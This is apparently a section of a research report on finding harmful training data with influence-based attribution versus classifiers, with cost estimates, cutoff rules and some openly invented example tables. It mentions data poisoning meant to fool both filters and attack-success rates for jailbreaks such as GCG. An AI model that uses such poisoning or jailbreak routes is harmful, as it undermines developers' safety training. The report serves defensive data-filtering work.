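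Beam therefore seems to have had no equivalent of the biology filter. It scored 52% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection nevertheless rates the added biological risk as limited, because other open models can already do about as much. That argument weakens the case for any one company to filter as long as its competitors don't. If all of them had filtered, Beam's score would count as a new risk.

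### Attribution before the model exists

*DATE-LM* directly compares attribution with methods that need less compute on pretraining data, but it selects data for capability, not safety. Jiao and colleagues took checkpoints of a 1B model after 10,000 and 30,000 steps of pretraining, then trained them for another 200 steps on web pages chosen by each method. For most methods, the reference set was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives average accuracy on seven other tests and the compute required relative to choosing pages at random.

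| Method | Accuracy from 10,000 steps | Accuracy from 30,000 steps | Computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 46.73% | 49.83% | 1× |
| Matching words (BM25) | 47.49% | 50.26% | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 47.54% | 50.23% | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56% | 50.26% | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76% | 50.13% | 1.13× |
| Quality classifier | 47.73% | 50.63% | 1.07× |

The quality classifier, which rates how educational a page is, slightly outperformed gradient similarity with about a tenth of the compute. Word matching did about as well as gradient similarity. All the differences are small, and each method used its best setting for how random its selection was. With poor settings, some attribution methods did worse than random selection.

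Computing a page's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so gradient similarity uses 11 times the compute of training alone when it scores ten pages for each one it keeps. Representation similarity skips the backward pass, which cuts the scoring compute to about a third and the total to 4.3 times. Both totals match the table. A safety filter would need much less scoring per page kept because it keeps nearly everything. If it removes 5% of the pages, it scores only about 1.05 pages for each one it keeps, and gradient similarity would roughly double the compute of training. Scoring with a model one-fortieth the size would add less than 3%.

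The best evidence on whether such a small model's scores are useful for safety comes from *IF-GUIDE* by Coalson and colleagues, as described in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026). Coalson and colleagues trained a model of 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to its toxic output. Removing whole documents worked poorly. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

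Document scores were raised by real abuse, but also by common function words and odd tokens in harmless pages. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. They left the documents in the corpus but penalised the model during pretraining for predicting the tokens in these clusters, which made up about 2% of the data. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency. Penalising the tokens selected with the small model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters.

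That effect on toxicity is much larger than any document filter in this section achieved. But the larger models trained on the same text that the small one had scored, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a new corpus without repeating the attribution. Matlin and colleagues also point out that nobody has compared the method, including the compute EK-FAC requires, with a low-compute classifier that reads individual tokens.

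### Small models that imitate influence scores

Another way to reduce the computing needed is to calculate gradients for a small sample and train a faster model to predict the resulting scores for everything else. MATES does this for data selection, which is why it needed only 13% more computing than random selection in the table. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) applied the idea to toxic data.

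They start with a sample of training examples and a sample of references, and compute the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair. A small encoder then turns each text into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder until the similarity between two lists matches the similarity between the two gradients. The loss combines two goals:

loss = α(1 − ρ) + (1 − α)K.

Here ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true similarities, which keeps the whole ranking in order. K measures how far the encoder's distribution of influence over the examples differs from the true one, with more weight on the most influential examples. The constant α balances the two terms.

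Kachler and colleagues tested the encoder on the XSTest-Response task from *DATE-LM*, with and without refusals in the data, using Pythia-1B as the model.

| Method | AUPRC without refusals | AUPRC with refusals | Time with refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LESS | 0.758 | 0.659 | 4,801 s |
| Gradient similarity | 0.689 | 0.631 | 1,373 s |
| Influcoder | 0.714 | 0.646 | 126 s, plus 247 s of setup |
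| Same encoder, untrained on influence | 0.554 | 0.544 | 126 s |

Influcoder performed nearly as well as LESS and, once set up, was 38 times as fast. At these speeds, 1,000 processors would take about two weeks to score Beam's 97 billion pages with Influcoder and a year and a half with LESS.

The untrained encoder already reached 0.544 by comparing the content of texts, so learning from gradients added only about 0.1. The trained encoder takes only text as input, which makes it a kind of classifier whose labels came from influence scores instead of a harm taxonomy. It doesn't reflect anything the model has learned since the encoder was trained. It also shares a weakness of classifiers, since its performance drops significantly on data unlike its training sample, according to Kachler and colleagues. This is a serious limitation for filtering a web corpus, and they have not tested the encoder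 on one.

A probe from an early checkpoint would avoid some of these problems. The results of Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that a developer could pause after the first 1% of pretraining, extract a direction for malice and use it to score the remaining documents. The early probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, and nobody has checked whether they rank documents well enough for filtering.

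All these shortcuts assume that high influence scores identify the right documents. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested this for pretraining data by checking whether the examples that influence functions ranked highest had the property under study. These examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the behaviour, model size and method. A developer who deleted the highest-ranked documents would therefore remove some text that is merely related to the harm.

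Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to learn what kinds of text cause a behaviour rather than to list documents to delete. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it was made for, whereas a finding such as "insults in forum threads cause most of the toxicity" could also guide a filter that needs little compute on the next corpus. They offer no experiments, but say they would be proved wrong if filters derived from attribution performed worse than ordinary classifiers on new data when both used the same total compute, including the compute for attribution.

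## Setting the cutoff, counting the cost and using both methods

A fine-tuning dataset is usually small enough that a team can score it with both methods, read part of it and train on it several times. Suppose a team has 50,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model, 500 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) and 30 hours for reading examples. The figures for this team's data are invented, but the computing times come from published running times.

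### Setting aside the safety demonstrations

Attribution often misidentifies refusals as harmful answers, so the team should remove the safety demonstrations from the dataset before ranking the rest, and put them back afterwards. Some of the demonstrations come from known safety datasets and are easy to find by source. WildGuard's labels can help find the others.

The team should protect an example from removal only if the prompt is harmful, the response refuses, and the response contains nothing harmful. This rule doesn't protect an answer that begins "I can't help with that" and then explains how to force a lock. It also doesn't protect needless refusals of harmless requests, which the team may want to remove anyway.

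Other small subsets may also need protection. Tülu 3 includes a few hard-coded examples that teach the model facts about itself. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the gradient filter removed 54.2% of them and the LLM judge removed 87.5%.

The team sets aside 2,000 safety demonstrations, which leaves 48,000 examples to filter.

### Choosing a cutoff

The simplest rule is top-K removal, which removes the K highest-ranked examples. It is convenient if K is the number of examples people have time to read, but it ignores how many unsafe examples there are. Pan and colleagues measured detection among the top 100 in a dataset with 65 unsafe examples, so at least 35 of the 100 were safe. Jiao and colleagues removed 30 examples from datasets with 66 to 97 unsafe ones, so more than half of the unsafe examples remained.

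Removing a fixed fraction adjusts for the size of the dataset but has the same weakness. When Reddy and colleagues tried several fractions on a 1B Llama model, removing 20% worked best and removing 40% eliminated the benefit. The best fraction could be quite different for a dataset that nobody had cleaned.

A calibrated threshold uses labels from the team's own data. Let B be the damage from keeping one unsafe example and G the loss from removing one good example. If a share q of a group is unsafe, removing the group is worthwhile when qB > (1 − q)G, which means

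q > G / (B + G).

If the team considers keeping an unsafe example ten times as bad as losing a good one, it should remove any group in which more than 1 in 11 examples (about 9%) are unsafe. This is only a rough guide, because some unsafe examples do more damage than others.

To apply the rule, people label a random sample from each range of scores. The table shows invented results for a moderation classifier.

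| Classifier score | Examples | Labeled | Unsafe in sample | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 800 | 100 | 3 | 24 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 |

The cutoff should be 0.7. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag 1,500 examples, but 800 of them would come from a range where only about 3% are unsafe. The average precision for everything above 0.5 would still be 26%, which looks acceptable next to the 9% rule, so the team should look at the share of unsafe examples close to the cutoff instead.

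Estimates from small samples are uncertain. If 3 of 100 labeled examples are unsafe, the true share could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. If 6 had been unsafe, the range would have included 9%, and the team would have needed to label more examples. Labeling these 400 takes nearly seven hours at one example a minute.

Labels help only when a reader can recognise the harm. Nobody can tell by reading a list of desk tips how much training on it will weaken a model's refusals. For such data, the team has to retrain with several cutoffs and compare the resulting models.

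Hu and colleagues automated this search in GradShield, their filter for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data:

1. Fine-tune on all the data and test the model's safety. If it passes, stop.
2. If it fails, score every example. Fit the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two, and use the mixture only if it fits much better. Set the threshold from the chosen fit.
3. Remove the examples above the threshold, fine-tune the original model again, and test its safety and its performance on the customer's task.
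4. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it does badly on the task, raise it. After a set number of rounds, reject the dataset.

The procedure was tested on mixtures of dialogue summaries and openly harmful answers. When up to 30% of the data was harmful, one round of filtering reduced attack success to 1% or 2%. When 50% was harmful, attack success was 26% after the first round and 1% after the second. When 90% was harmful, it was 95% after the first round and 25% after the second.

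Summaries and harmful answers form two distinct groups, which makes a threshold easier to find. Scores for ordinary instruction data may not separate so clearly. Testing cutoffs repeatedly on the same requests also tends to lead to one that happens to suit those requests, so the team should keep other requests for the final test.

### Removing the same number at random

The team needs a control model trained on the same 48,000 examples with the same number removed at random, because shrinking the dataset can by itself change how safe the model is.

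In Reddy and colleagues' results, comparing with random removal made the filter's estimated effect smaller for one model and larger for another. With Llama 3.1 8B, filtering lowered the success of GCG attacks by 4.7 points, but random removal lowered it by 2, so only 2.7 points of the drop can be credited to the filter. With Qwen 3 1.7B, filtering was 10.7 points better than no filtering but 15 points better than random removal, because random removal made the model less safe.

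The team could also run a control that randomly removes the same number of examples from each source as the filter did. A filter that removes 8% of one maths collection and 32% of a set of hand-written conversations changes the mixture of sources as well as which examples remain. If the filter did no better than this control, the change in the mixture could explain its benefit, and the team could use less of those sources instead of filtering.

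Each version of the data needs several training runs. If the attack success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of k runs has a standard error of s√(2/k). With a standard deviation of 3 points and three runs each, the standard error is 2.4 points. A difference of less than about 5 points could therefore easily be chance.

The team should measure needless refusals separately from safety. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and separately reports how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound alarming.

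### Setup cost and cost per example

The cost of scoring n examples is

total cost = S + cn,

where S is the setup cost and c the cost per example. The table gives published times for scoring with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It leaves out most setup costs.

| Study | Method | Examples | Time | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kowal and colleagues | Simple probe | 1,000 | 57 s | 0.06 |
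| Kowal and colleagues | Influence function | 1,000 | 1,161 s | 1.16 |
| Jiao and colleagues, safety test | Gradient similarity | about 10,000 | 8 GPU-hours | 2.9 |
| Jiao and colleagues, safety test | LESS | about 10,000 | 9 GPU-hours | 3.2 |
| Jiao and colleagues, data selection | Representation similarity | 200,000 | 4 GPU-hours | 0.07 |
| Jiao and colleagues, data selection | Gradient similarity | 200,000 | 9 GPU-hours | 0.16 |

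Running times from different experiments are not comparable. Even within Jiao and colleagues' work, gradient similarity took 18 times as long per example in the safety test as in the data selection test. The selection test used a newer processor, and its examples may also have been shorter. The team should time each method on a few hundred of its own examples before budgeting.

Second-order methods, which correct for curvature, are the hardest to run on large models. In Jiao and colleagues' safety test, EK-FAC took 12 GPU-hours on a 1B Llama model, compared with 1.25 for gradient similarity, and they could not run it on the 8B model. But Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC on 7B and 8B models by applying it only to the attention layers. They found that using only every fifth or sixth layer usually gave nearly the same scores, with correlations above 0.9. For medical advice and maths mistakes,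 the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.7.

Setup can take longer than scoring when the dataset is small. By default, Kowal and colleagues estimate the curvature from 5,000 examples, and their 1,161 seconds for scoring 1,000 examples exclude this step. If estimating the curvature takes as long per example as scoring, it adds about 5,800 seconds, which is five times as long as scoring 1,000 examples but only about a tenth as long as scoring 48,000. Probes also require setup, as in Goodfire's OLMo 2 study.

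A ready-made classifier needs almost no setup beyond the labels for choosing a cutoff. It also needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Jiao and colleagues estimate that the backward pass costs about the same again when the model is fine-tuned with LoRA. A classifier with C parameters is therefore cheaper per example than gradients from a model with M parameters when

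2C < 4M, or C < 2M.

In their data selection test, gradients took 9 hours and forward passes took 4, which roughly fits this estimate. By the same estimate, running a 3B classifier takes about a fifth as much compute as calculating gradients with an 8B model.

Attribution can take less compute if the team takes the gradients from a much smaller model, as Reddy and colleagues did with a 0.6B model in their one-hour run. It can also take less labor when no existing classifier covers the harm. Labeling 20,000 examples for a new classifier at one a minute would take 333 hours, while attribution might need only 30 reference answers.

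For this team, however, training will take far more GPU time than scoring. In Jiao and colleagues' safety test, training on about 10,000 examples took 24 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 4 for a 1B model. The table shows these times scaled up to the team's dataset.

| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---:|
| Score all the data with an 8B classifier | 18 |
| Score 48,000 examples with LESS on the 8B model | 43 |
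| Train a 1B model nine times to compare filters | 180 |
| Train the 8B model twice, after filtering and after random removal | 240 |
| Total | 481 |

The 18-hour estimate for the classifier is based on the assumption that a forward pass takes four-ninths as long as computing a gradient. Scoring with both methods uses only 13% of the total compute, so leaving one out would save little. A team with only 150 GPU-hours could train the 8B model only once, so it could not test whether attribution had helped. It would do better to use a classifier and check the results by reading.

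The two runs of the 8B model are a weak test. With one run each and a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference of less than about 8 points could be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues estimate that GradShield makes fine-tuning with four passes over the data take 25% longer, because scoring takes about as long as one pass. This estimate leaves out retraining after filtering. A dataset that fails the first safety test needs about nine passes if one round of filtering is enough: four for the first run, one for scoring and four for the second run. Each further round adds at most four more. A dataset that passes the first test needs only four.

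### Revising the policy or the reference set

If the team revises its written policy, it must rerun a policy-following classifier on the whole dataset. A fixed-category classifier may need new labels and further training.

Changing the reference set takes much less computation if the team has stored the training gradients. With LESS, each stored gradient has 8,192 numbers, so 48,000 of them take up about 0.8 GB at two bytes per number. Computing gradients for 30 new references at 3.2 seconds each takes about a minute and a half, and comparing them with the stored gradients is quick.

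These savings can make up for attribution's slower first run. At the speeds in Jiao and colleagues' data selection test, an 8B classifier would need 4 hours for each version of the policy, while attribution by gradient similarity would need 9 hours once, plus a few minutes for each new reference set. After two revisions, the classifier would have taken 12 hours and attribution a little over 9. With a 3B classifier, attribution would take less total time only after about six revisions.

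If the team changes the model, the classifier's scores remain valid, but it should compute the gradients again because influence rankings can differ considerably between models. Revising the policy or reference set also changes the scores, so people have to label new samples near the cutoff.

### Combining the two methods

One way to combine the methods is to run the classifier first and use the unsafe examples it finds as references for attribution. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with DABUF. DABUF removes only the examples that attribution ranks highest, so a confirmed unsafe example could rank too low and stay in the data. A team should remove the confirmed examples directly and use attribution to look for others like them.

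Running attribution only on examples that the classifier scores as at least slightly suspicious avoids most of the gradient computation, but it skips harmless-looking examples such as the desk tips.

The team can also score all the data with both methods and compare which examples each one flags. Nobody seems to have published a retraining test of this approach, so the numbers below are again invented. The classifier flags the 700 examples that score above 0.7, and attribution flags its top 1,000. A careful reader would call 500 of the 48,000 examples unsafe, although a real team could only estimate that number.

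| Flagged by | Examples | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both methods | 250 | 220 | 88% |
| Classifier only | 450 | 140 | 31% |
| Attribution only | 750 | 80 | 11% |
| Neither | 46,550 | 60 | 0.1% |

The team can remove only the examples on both lists, all the examples on either list, or the examples on both lists plus any on just one list that reviewers find unsafe.

| Removed | Examples | Precision | Recall |
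|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier's list | 700 | 51% | 72% |
| Attribution's list | 1,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Intersection | 250 | 88% | 44% |
| Union | 1,450 | 30% | 88% |
| Intersection and confirmed disagreements | 470 | 94% | 88% |

Reading the 1,200 disagreements would take 20 hours. If the reviewers have less time, they should start with the examples that only the classifier flagged, where about one in three is unsafe, compared with one in nine of those that only attribution flagged.

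If the reviewers make no mistakes, the review removes as many unsafe examples as the union does and keeps 980 more good ones, about 2% of the data. That may not be worth 20 hours if the good examples are ordinary conversations, but it could be if many of them concern one subject or come from one group of writers. Without a review, even the attribution-only group is worth removing under the 9% rule, though only barely.

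Someone who plants data can manipulate both kinds of score, so a low score from either method does not prove that an example is safe.

Reviewers would also return 670 of the attribution-only examples to the dataset because they look harmless. Some of these may be the very examples that weaken refusals. The nine runs of the 1B model can test this, with three runs on each of these versions of the data:

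- without the 470 examples in the last row of the table
- without those 470 and the 670 disputed examples
- without those 470 and 670 others, chosen at random from the same sources as the disputed ones

If attack success is clearly lower in the second version than in the other two, the team should leave out the disputed examples. If the versions differ by less than about 5 points, the test cannot show whether those examples do any harm, and the team has little reason to discard them.
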